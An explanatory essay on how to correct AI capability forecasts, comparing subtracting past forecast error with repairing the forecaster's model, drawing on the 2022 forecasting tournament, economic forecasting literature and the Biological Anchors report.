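# Correcting AI capability forecasts: repairing their causes of error or subtracting their past error

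## Forecast error, bias and the two ways to correct it

AI capability forecasting means estimating how well AI systems will perform particular tasks by a particular date. A forecast might concern a score on a mathematics test, how much a company will spend training its largest model, or the year in which a system could guide an amateur through dangerous laboratory work. In the first half of the 2020s, many of these forecasts were too low, including some by people with excellent records on other subjects. Anyone using new forecasts could correct for this in two ways. They could look for the mistake in the reasoning and fix it, or they could ignore the reasoning, measure how far past forecasts fell short on average, and raise the new ones by that much.

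### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including specialists in AI and the other dangers under discussion. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

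By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Three of the 38 concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems from year to year. Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

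| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest problems with free-form answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | Proofs at the level of a gold medallist | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The percentages come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Each is the chance a group had given to the result AI systems went on to achieve. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

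The four questions were far from independent, because progress in large language models lay behind all four results. A forecaster who underrated those models would miss all four for that one reason. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which overstates how unlikely the misses were. Together, the four results are probably stronger evidence than a single surprise but a good deal weaker than four independent ones.

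The experts' lead also rests on few people. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts only five AI specialists among those who answered. They put the probability at 9%, while about thirty superforecasters put it at 1%. In a companion piece, Hadshar cautioned that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy, shown mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, extends to technical fields like AI.

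The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their misses on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Any correction that their AI forecasts need therefore cannot be applied to all their other forecasts.

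Some forecasts were accurate. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, had been commissioning forecasts of MATH and MMLU since 2021, and in July 2022 he registered his own. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, which is about what one hopes for, though two questions are not many. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts look much worse. They gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Around the time those forecasts were due, the language model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and Steinhardt allows that some of them may have run out of time in the first round.

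### Error, bias and scatter

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast that was too low has a negative error. The forecasters Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 expected a best MATH score of 12.7% by mid-2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, so their error was −37.6 percentage points.

Bias is the average error over many forecasts. Scatter is how widely the errors spread around that average, and the usual measure of it is the standard deviation. An offset is a fixed correction equal to the past bias, which one subtracts from each new forecast; subtracting a negative number means that the forecast goes up. Here are two invented forecasters with five past errors each, in points:

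| | Past errors | Bias | Scatter | Typical miss | Typical miss after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | −12, −8, −10, −11, −9 | −10 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Forecaster B | −40, +25, −15, +20, −40 | −10 | 28.1 | 29.8 | 28.1 |

The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the scatter squared. That sum is 100 + 2 for A and 100 + 790 for B. An offset can remove only the first term, so the same upward correction of ten points eliminates most of A's typical miss but little of B's. B's five errors are also too far apart to establish a bias at all. The standard error of their average is about 14 points, so the −10 could easily be luck.

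Averaging over a crowd reduces the other term, the error that differs from one forecaster to the next. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, because one person's mistakes cancel another's. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that the whole crowd shares. The medians still did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, though that result covers all the resolved questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur.

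AI forecasts can be bad without being biased. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of an AI tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Pooled across all the questions, the crowd's errors showed no evidence of bias in either direction, so an offset would not have helped.

### The choice of scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing forecast errors. No score can exceed 100%, so a forecast of 10% can be too low by up to 90 points, but a forecast of 90% by only 10. As systems improve and scores approach 100%, errors in points have to shrink even if forecasters have not become any better at forecasting.

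For example, the tournament's AI experts gave a median forecast of 80% on MATH for 2024. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, that forecast could be at most 20 points too low, about half the 2022 miss of 37.6 points. Adding the 2022 miss to the forecast as an offset would have given 117.6%.

Correcting the odds instead of the percentage keeps the forecast below 100%. The 2021 forecast of 12.7% means about 0.145 right answers for every wrong one, and the actual score of 50.3% means about 1.01, so the forecast odds were too low by a factor of about seven. A forecast of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, and multiplying those odds by seven gives 28 to one, or about 96.5%. The two forecasts came from different crowds, so this only illustrates the arithmetic. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the factor of seven into an amount they can add or subtract.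 The method assumes that 100% is attainable, but mistakes in a test's answer key lower the true ceiling, so errors near the top are still distorted.

Many of the quantities that matter, such as spending and time horizon, have no ceiling and grow by multiplication. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A forecast's error for such quantities is naturally measured as a factor, which is easy to see on a logarithmic scale. For example, superforecasters in the tournament predicted how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median was 0.32 million tonnes, and the outcome was 0.01 million. The error of 0.31 million tonnes is negligible next to the world's emissions, but the forecast was 32 times too high.

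An offset can correct either the level of a forecast or its growth rate. Suppose forecasters underestimate growth by half a doubling a year. Their forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year and by a factor of 5.7 after five. A level offset learned from one-year forecasts would then be far too small for a five-year forecast, while a growth-rate offset would work for both.

### From a wrong rate to a wrong date

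People who plan safeguards mostly want to know when a system will cross a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it is judged to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for instance, rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. A model could be rated high for chemical, biological and nuclear risk if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. A model reached that level in 2025. The median forecaster in a survey for that year had given this a 30% chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

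The step from rate to date is short. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the threshold lies *n* doublings above the best current system, the crossing comes after *n* × *d* months. Take a time horizon of one hour and a threshold of 64 hours, which is six doublings. A forecaster who believes in a doubling time of seven months expects the crossing in 42 months. If the true doubling time is four months, it comes in 24, and the forecast is a year and a half late. For a threshold twelve doublings away, the same mistake about the rate makes the forecast three years late. A correction in months would therefore fit only thresholds at one particular distance. (The sign also flips: a forecaster who underrates progress has a negative error on the level and a positive error on the date.)

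With realistic numbers, the forecast dates can move by decades. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive. One input is the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs. Epoch's default was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11% and the experts' about 6% to 20%. Both groups also expected slower gains from better algorithms. The median arrival year was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input. Nobody can yet call the 29 years between Epoch's median and the superforecasters' a forecast error, since the outcome is unknown, and Epoch had research that appeared only after the tournament closed.

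In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when language models would reach certain abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team as of April 2025.

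So most of the forecasts were late by more than five years, and probably by a good deal more, since "after 2030" has no upper limit. OODA Loop's *AI outsmarts virus experts in the lab raising biohazard fears* reports a different result from the same test, in which virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas and o3 scored 43.8%. But the forecasts were about matching the best team, which is harder than beating the average individual.

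The experts' error about the date lowered their estimate of risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI had matched the top team by early 2026. The experts gave the lower number as their baseline because most of them thought AI was years from meeting that condition. Once AI met it, their conditional forecast implied a risk up to five times as high, before allowing for safeguards, which they thought could remove most of the increase. The 1.5% may also be wrong, because a test score is only an indirect measure of how much AI helps people with lab work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their outbreak estimates after a randomized trial of that help in mid-2025.

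### The two corrections

Repairing a forecast means changing the model behind it to account for a cause that earlier forecasts left out or misjudged, then forecasting again. Subtracting means leaving the forecasters' reasoning unchanged and subtracting the offset in their past forecasts from their next one.

The tournament's teams had to write down their reasons, which leaves plenty to check and repair. On spending, Hadshar quotes teams that thought training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that the days of easy money might be over, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Each of these claims can be checked against what happened. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. That error looks fixable, but it may not be the whole problem. With the superforecasters'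 own inputs, Epoch's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the Institute asked them directly, under a somewhat different definition, they said 3.75%. Better inputs would not close that gap if the forecasters don't believe the model.

Subtracting past error avoids this problem because it doesn't require explaining why the forecasts were low. At least one participant was already correcting this way informally, without a numerical offset. They had seen how badly Steinhardt's first forecasters did on MATH and took that record as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

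However, the offset is estimated from a particular period. Suppose that from 2020 to 2025 forecasters expected some AI ability to double once a year, and it doubled twice a year. The bias is −1 doubling a year. If they forecast one doubling a year again, the offset raises the forecast to two, which is right if the pace holds. Now suppose that shortages of data, electricity or money slow the pace to one doubling a year. The original forecast would have been right without the correction, and after three years the corrected forecast is eight times too high. A repaired model could predict the slowdown if it includes whichever input runs short.

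## The case for subtracting the past error

Economists were correcting forecasts by their past errors long before language models existed. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) analysed predictions from banks, large companies and financial magazines. The forecasters often did not explain how they had reached their predictions, so Mincer and Zarnowitz worked from the record of forecasts and outcomes. They argued that if a forecaster had been too low year after year, raising every forecast by the average shortfall would have made the old forecasts more accurate. It should also improve new ones, provided that the process behind the outcomes and the forecaster's method both stay basically unchanged.

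### Correcting without a diagnosis

Repairing a forecast requires knowing what went wrong with it, and that can stay unclear for years. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) attribute most systematic forecast failure to location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level or growth rate of the variable being forecast. They add that the political, financial or technological changes behind such shifts are generally easier to understand afterwards than at the time. A forecaster can subtract the past error before understanding what caused it.

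Subtracting the past error also corrects for causes that nobody has found. Suppose a forecaster has been too low by 1.2 doublings a year, and a post-mortem traces 0.8 of that to underestimating spending and algorithmic progress. Repairing the model corrects the 0.8, while an offset corrects the full 1.2, as long as the unexplained 0.4 continues. If the 0.4 was luck, the offset wrongly adds it to future forecasts.

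The psychological argument for working this way goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that Kahneman and Tversky published as a paper in 1979. They distinguish an internal approach to prediction, which works through the details of the case, from an external approach, which looks at how similar cases turned out. A building will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. People who consider the hazards one at a time tend to miss this and schedule too little time. A forecaster using the external approach looks at how long such projects usually take.

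AI forecasts could be too low for a similar reason. A forecaster who considers possible sources of faster progress one by one may rightly judge each unlikely, yet underestimate the chance that at least one of them will occur. The parallel is partial because progress can also meet many separate obstacles, and overlooking those would make a forecast too high.

Kahneman and Tversky also suggested changing the unit of comparison, from a product's cost to the percentage by which it overran its budget. Two new products may have unrelated costs, but their percentage overruns can be compared because similar planning habits produce both. An offset applies the same idea to AI forecasts. A mathematics score and a training budget are hard to compare, but the amounts by which forecasters underestimated them can be averaged on a suitable scale.

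Forecasters who are simply told to be bolder, rather than given a calculated correction, may still adjust too little. Kahneman and Tversky observed that a mistaken intuition stays compelling even to people who know it is mistaken. Planners who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they anchor on their first estimate. The tournament participant who took Steinhardt's record as a warning may well have adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. However, Kahneman and Tversky offered their own corrective procedures as suggestions and had not tested them systematically.

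An offset is also hard to adjust to suit a forecaster's preferences. Someone repairing a model chooses which causes to add and how strong to make them, and can often find a combination that gives the answer they already favoured. Economists knew this problem from the adjustments they made by hand. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that in the 1960s people called these "ad hoc factors" and even "con adjustments". Hendry once criticised a forecaster at the US Federal Reserve for using them, because he thought a good model shouldn't need any, but he later helped to work out why they succeed.

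A fixed rule removes most of this freedom, but somebody still has to decide which past forecasts count. If the list includes the tournament's forecasts of hydrogen costs and carbon removal, which were too optimistic, the measured tendency to underestimate technological progress shrinks and may reverse. The remedy is to settle the list, the scale and the period before seeing the next forecast, and to publish all three. Anyone can then repeat the calculation without knowing anything about machine learning.

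### From a record of errors to an offset

The procedure starts with a collection of forecasts whose outcomes are known. The collection should be complete, such as every AI question in a tournament, because the forecasts people remember are often the ones that failed badly. Questions about when something will happen can still bias the average. If forecasters in 2022 predicted when each of twenty milestones would arrive, then in 2026 the errors are known only for the milestones that have arrived. Averaging those errors leaves out the later milestones, so it makes the forecasters look more prone to predicting dates that were too late than they really were. Questions with a fixed closing date, such as the best score on a test at the end of 2024, don't have this problem.

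The forecaster next chooses a scale, using log odds for scores with a ceiling and logarithms or growth rates for quantities without one. The forecasts should also look about equally far ahead, unless the correction is to a growth rate. The forecaster then subtracts each outcome from its forecast, averages the differences and subtracts that average from the new forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz define an error as the outcome minus the forecast, so they add the average instead, with the same result.

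The time horizon gives a worked example. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) both put the doubling time at about four months.

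A forecaster who relied on the 2025 figure expected 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 doublings a year. The actual pace was 12 ÷ 4 = 3.00, so her error was 1.71 − 3.00 = −1.29. If she forecasts 1.71 again, subtracting −1.29 gives 3.00. For a system that starts with a time horizon of one hour, the correction raises the forecast for a year later from 3.3 hours to 8.

The corrected forecast's exact match with the recent pace is no evidence that the method works. Because the forecaster kept her forecast unchanged and subtracted a single past error, her own number cancels out, leaving the latest observed rate. She could have got the same result by extending the current trend.

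The offset starts to differ from the trend when her view changes. Suppose she learns of new data centres and raises her next forecast to 2.00. The corrected forecast is then 3.29, which reflects the news and removes her usual shortfall. But if she raised it to 2.00 because she noticed that her last forecast was too low, she has already made part of the correction, and the offset makes that part again. Mincer and Zarnowitz's condition that the forecaster's method stay the same rules out this double correction.

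Correcting for past error is safer in doublings per year than in months per doubling. In months, her error was 7 − 4 = 3, and subtracting 3 from 7 also gives the right answer. But if a colleague expects a doubling every three months, subtracting the same three months gives a doubling time of zero, which means infinitely fast progress. In doublings per year, correcting for her error raises the colleague's forecast from 4.00 to 5.29, or one doubling every 2.3 months, which may be wrong but is at least possible.

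### Correcting the slope

A single offset moves every forecast by the same amount. That is too crude if forecasters are nearly right about slow trends and far too low about fast ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz handle this by fitting a straight line to the record:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + remainder

Here *a* is a constant, *b* is the slope, and the remainder is whatever the line misses. The corrected version of a new forecast is *a* + *b* × forecast. The economist Henri Theil had called this the "optimal linear correction". If *b* equals 1, this is the plain offset. If *b* is above 1, high forecasts need a larger increase than low ones. If *b* is below 1, the forecasts are too spread out, and the correction pulls them together.

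In an invented example, four forecasts of AI growth rates are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 doublings a year, and the outcomes are 0.6, 1.3, 2.7 and 3.4. The bias is −0.75, so a plain offset raises a new forecast of 0.5 to 1.25 and one of 2.0 to 2.75. The fitted line, with *a* = −0.45 and *b* = 1.96, raises the first only to 0.53 and the second to 3.47. The line comes much closer than the offset to the example's outcomes at both ends.

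Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the average squared error into the part that comes from bias, the part that comes from a wrong slope, and the rest. One of their sources had forecast four features of the American economy for about a decade from 1953:

| What the source forecast | Share of squared error from bias | Share from slope | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 39.4% | 5.4% | 55.2% |
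| Consumer spending | 76.2% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Business investment in plant and equipment | 4.2% | 44.1% | 51.7% |
| Industrial production | 1.7% | 3.1% | 95.1% |

An offset could have removed three-quarters of the squared error in the consumer spending forecasts but almost none in the industrial production forecasts, even though the same people made both. For investment, the problem was the slope of outcomes against forecasts, which was 0.605. A forecast of $40 billion should have been lowered to about $37.5 billion, and one of $25 billion raised to about $28.4 billion.

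These shares somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same ten or eleven years used to fit the lines. They do show that bias depends on both the forecaster and the quantity being forecast. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) found something similar in quarterly surveys of American forecasters that began in 1968. The inflation forecasts, which tended to be too low, did badly on tests for a zero constant and a slope of 1, while forecasts of several other variables generally did much better. An offset learned from benchmark scores may therefore be wrong for training costs, even if the same panel of experts forecasts both.

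Kahneman and Tversky correct the slope without a long record. Their example is a publisher who is impressed by a manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies, when books of that kind average 4,000. Suppose that, given two manuscripts, he can tell which will sell better 80% of the time. They convert this success rate into an index of predictability that is 0 at 50%, the rate expected by chance, and 1 at 100%. His index is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so he should keep 60% of the gap between his estimate and the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

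The index is a proxy for the correlation between predictions and outcomes. When predictions vary as widely as outcomes, that correlation equals the slope of Mincer and Zarnowitz's line, so the two methods give the same correction. Kahneman and Tversky concede that predictions corrected this way will hardly ever predict an exceptional result. They answer that forecasters can catch a few exceptional results only by also predicting many that don't happen.

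For AI forecasts, the slope is harder to estimate than the offset because estimating it requires forecasts that differ substantially from one another. If past forecasters all expected between 1.5 and 2 doublings a year, their record provides very little basis for correcting a forecast of 4.

### Few forecasts and one surprise

The publisher's mistake was to fully trust a strong impression based on weak evidence. The same mistake is possible with an offset. A large average error from a handful of forecasts may be mostly bias or mostly chance, so it is sensible to apply only part of it.

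Mincer and Zarnowitz tested whether a bias was statistically significant. Anyone who corrects only when the result is significant will make a full correction on one side of the line and none on the other. Shrinkage is more gradual. It multiplies the measured bias by a factor between 0 and 1:

factor = *B* ÷ (*B* + *V*)

*B* is the variance of the prior distribution for the true bias, which is centred on zero. *V* is the variance of the measured average as an estimate of that bias. When the record is long and varied, *V* is small and the factor is close to 1. If the uncertainties follow normal distributions, this factor gives the smallest expected squared error.

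Ordinarily *V* falls steadily as forecasts accumulate, because separate accidents cancel. They don't cancel if all the forecasts missed the same thing. Write each error as the true bias, plus a surprise that hit every forecast, plus an accident peculiar to that forecast. If the surprise has variance *C* and the accidents have variance *E*, the average of *n* errors has

*V* = *C* + *E* ÷ *n*

More forecasts reduce the second term but not the first. The next table applies this to the time-horizon example, assuming that every record has the same average error of −1.29. The standard deviations are invented: 1 doubling a year for plausible biases, 0.75 for a shared surprise and 0.5 for separate accidents.

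| Record behind the offset | Share of the offset to apply | Corrected forecast, doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forecast | 55% | 2.42 | 5.0 months |
| 4 forecasts, one shared surprise | 62% | 2.51 | 4.8 months |
| 100 forecasts, one shared surprise | 64% | 2.54 | 4.7 months |
| 4 forecasts, four separate surprises | 83% | 2.78 | 4.3 months |

If the same surprise affected every forecast, a hundred forecasts justify barely more correction than four. Four forecasts affected by four separate surprises justify a much larger correction than a hundred affected by the same one. The tournament's four AI results were far from independent, so they are closer to the second row than to the fourth.

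The choice of zero as the centre is debatable. It fits the tournament reasonably well, since the same forecasters were optimistic about green technology. Someone with independent evidence that AI forecasts run low could put the centre below zero and apply more of the correction. But that choice relies on judgement, which the plain offset was supposed to make unnecessary, and so do the invented standard deviations. Shrinkage makes the offset safer, but also less simple and less resistant to wishful thinking.

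### Intercept corrections in economics

Many economic forecasts come from equations with a constant term, or intercept. An intercept correction adjusts that constant to allow for recent errors, and in its simplest form it uses only the latest one. Clements and Hendry worked out when such corrections help in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996).

Subtracting the past error can correct a forecast for a shift in the rate of progress even if nobody has explained the shift. Suppose progress has averaged *m* doublings a year, with random variation around that, and a model forecasts *m*. The average then shifts to *m* + *d* and stays there, but the model still forecasts *m*. If the latest year's progress was *m* + *d* + *u*, where *u* is that year's random variation, the error (forecast minus outcome) was −*d* − *u*. Subtracting it from the next forecast of *m* gives *m* + *d* +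 *u*, which on average equals the new rate, *m* + *d*.

The drawback is that the correction can't separate the lasting change from last year's accident, *u*, so it carries both forward. Next year has its own accident, *v*, and the corrected forecast misses by *u* − *v*. Because the two accidents are independent, the variance of the error doubles. Over longer forecasts, the old accident can enter again at every step, and Clements and Hendry show that the variance then more than doubles.

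In this simple case, subtracting the latest error reduces the typical miss when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the yearly variation. With a shift of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical miss falls from 1.38 to 0.71. With no shift, it rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Subtracting the average of the last four errors instead would lower the 0.71 to 0.56 in both cases, provided all four came after the shift. If some came before it, the correction would be too small.

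Clements and Hendry tried this on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, using data up to the end of 1979. Britain then went through a deep recession and a change in economic policy, and the model kept pulling its forecasts back toward a relationship that no longer held. Three years ahead, its forecasts of earnings were about 9% too high on average. Combining the bias and scatter they report gives these typical misses for earnings:

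| Quarters ahead | No correction | Latest error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 9.6% | 12.6% | 9.0% |

At twelve quarters, subtracting the latest error cut the bias from about 9% to 3% but made the forecasts worse overall, because the scatter more than tripled. Subtracting the average of four errors did better at every distance, though the gain at twelve quarters was small. Correcting an AI forecast several years ahead by one recent error is much like the case in the third column.

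Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, compare intercept corrections to insurance, because they help only when a shift has occurred and otherwise make forecasts less accurate. Their two examples come from the same recession. For British economic growth from 2008 to 2011, an intercept correction reduced a simple model's typical error from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where the relationship behind the forecasts had not shifted, a correction raised one model's typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10. Output fell by 6% and unemployment rose far less than earlier recessions would have suggested, so it would have been hard to say beforehand which forecast needed correcting.

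The same three economists had analysed a wider family of corrections a year earlier in *Robust approaches to forecasting*. According to their overview, the main condition for these corrections to reduce the typical miss is that the shift is large compared with the ordinary noise in the series. They also warn that a single odd observation could be either a shift, which calls for carrying the error forward, or a measurement error, which should be ignored. The same ambiguity arises when an AI benchmark has a faulty answer key, or when a score is inflated because the model had seen the questions in training.

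The correction also has to match the kind of shift. After a change in the growth rate, errors in the level keep growing, so Castle, Doornik and Hendry recognise a changed trend by a run of growing errors in the same direction. They applied the idea to British consumer prices, which began to climb steeply in 2021. Adjusting a single month left the next forecast on the old trend, and in their analysis a permanent step in the price level still falls behind a changed trend. Fitting a new trend worked much better. The trend they selected from two large errors in spring 2022 tracked prices for the next sixteen months with a typical miss of about 0.5%. They made these forecasts after the fact, but used only the data available at each date.

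This kind of correction gives no warning of the next shift, because past errors contain no information about a change that hasn't happened yet. In the simple case above, a second shift makes the corrected forecast wrong by the full size of that shift, and a return to the old pace makes it less accurate than an uncorrected forecast. The trend in British prices changed four times between the spring of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. Each time, the existing correction failed, and the economists needed one or two bad forecasts before they could fit another. That took a month or two because prices are published monthly, but it would take a year or two for a panel that forecasts AI once a year.

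## The case for repairing the forecaster's model

An offset based on past errors can't reflect a change in AI progress until the change has made at least one forecast wrong. A forecaster with a model of what drives progress can respond as soon as one of those drivers changes. If the largest AI companies cancelled half of their planned data centres, a forecaster whose model includes data centres could lower next year's forecast the same day.

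Repair also works where there is no past error to subtract. Many of the forecasts people care most about are for events that haven't happened, such as the arrival of AI that can do most human work. If a forecaster predicts that such AI will arrive in 2050, nobody can measure the error yet. But if the forecaster assumed that training budgets double every two years, anyone can compare that assumption with actual budgets long before 2050.

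A repair also applies to more than one quantity. A forecaster who discovers that algorithms are improving faster than she thought can use the new rate in her forecasts of test scores, time horizons and the cost of matching last year's best model. Each forecast will change by the amount the new rate implies for it, which a single offset can't achieve.

### From spending to effective compute

Many models of AI progress rest on effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

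physical compute = spending × computing power per dollar × length of training run

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic progress

Suppose a company trains a model on $1 billion worth of chips. Each dollar's worth does 10 billion useful operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying the three gives about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. If developers now need only a third as many operations as in some base year to get the same result, the effective compute is three times as large, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶. Spending here means the value of the chips, because rent would already include the length of the run, and multiplying by the length again would count it twice.

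Small mistakes compound quickly in a model like this. A forecaster who sets the yearly multiple for each of the four factors 10% too low gets a combined multiple about a third too low. After ten years, her estimate of effective compute is too low by a factor of 68.

Run length is the factor most likely to hit a limit. A company that wants a finished model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. Epoch AI uses a simple model of this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing, which gets shorter as the other factors improve faster. In the simplest version, those factors together improve at a continuous rate *g* a year, and the company can't upgrade during a run. A run of *L* years then yields effective compute proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. The best length is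 about 17 months if the other factors together double each year, and about five months if they grow tenfold.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than the other three. Epoch AI defines it as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Progress of 3 times a year means developers can match this year's best model next year with a third of the training compute.

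The formula treats algorithms and physical compute as separate factors, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm worth a factor of 2 in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 1,000 in one of 10²⁵. If its value rises smoothly between the two, then physical compute growing 3.6 times a year makes the algorithm about 1.4 times more valuable every year, even if nobody has a new idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that Forethought discusses, attributes the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining to a handful of such algorithms. If that is right, a slowdown in chips would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a model that treats the two as separate would overestimate the progress that remained.

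### From effective compute to capability

A forecaster also needs a rule for predicting ability from effective compute. The simplest is a threshold of effective compute above which a system can do a given task. Another is a curve giving the share of human tasks that AI could take over at each level of effective compute.

For the time horizon, a straight line on a logarithmic scale illustrates the idea. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or 1.71 times a year. If effective compute grew an estimated 10.7-fold a year over roughly the same period, each doubling of the time horizon went with about a fourfold increase in effective compute. A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow only fourfold next year would predict one doubling. Almost any two steadily growing quantities would fit a line like this, so the fit doesn't prove that one caused the other.

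### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast built this way is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had built such a model, so she used the human brain as a guide, in six different ways. Epoch AI lists the resulting estimates and the weight she gave to each:

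| Anchor | Assumption | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power learns from tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks lasting up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
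| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems did over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

In three of these, "horizon" means the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, which is different from METR's time horizon. Cotra kept the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

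Cotra then estimated when developers could afford that much computation. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years. Together, these estimates gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford the computation before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

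Because the model has separate inputs, people who disagree with its answer can find out which input they disagree about. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's inputs with those of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters but kept her training requirement. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the changes to spending and prices. Cotra had long-run spending doubling every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. She had prices halving every 2.5 years, while their answers implied a halving every 4.1 years.

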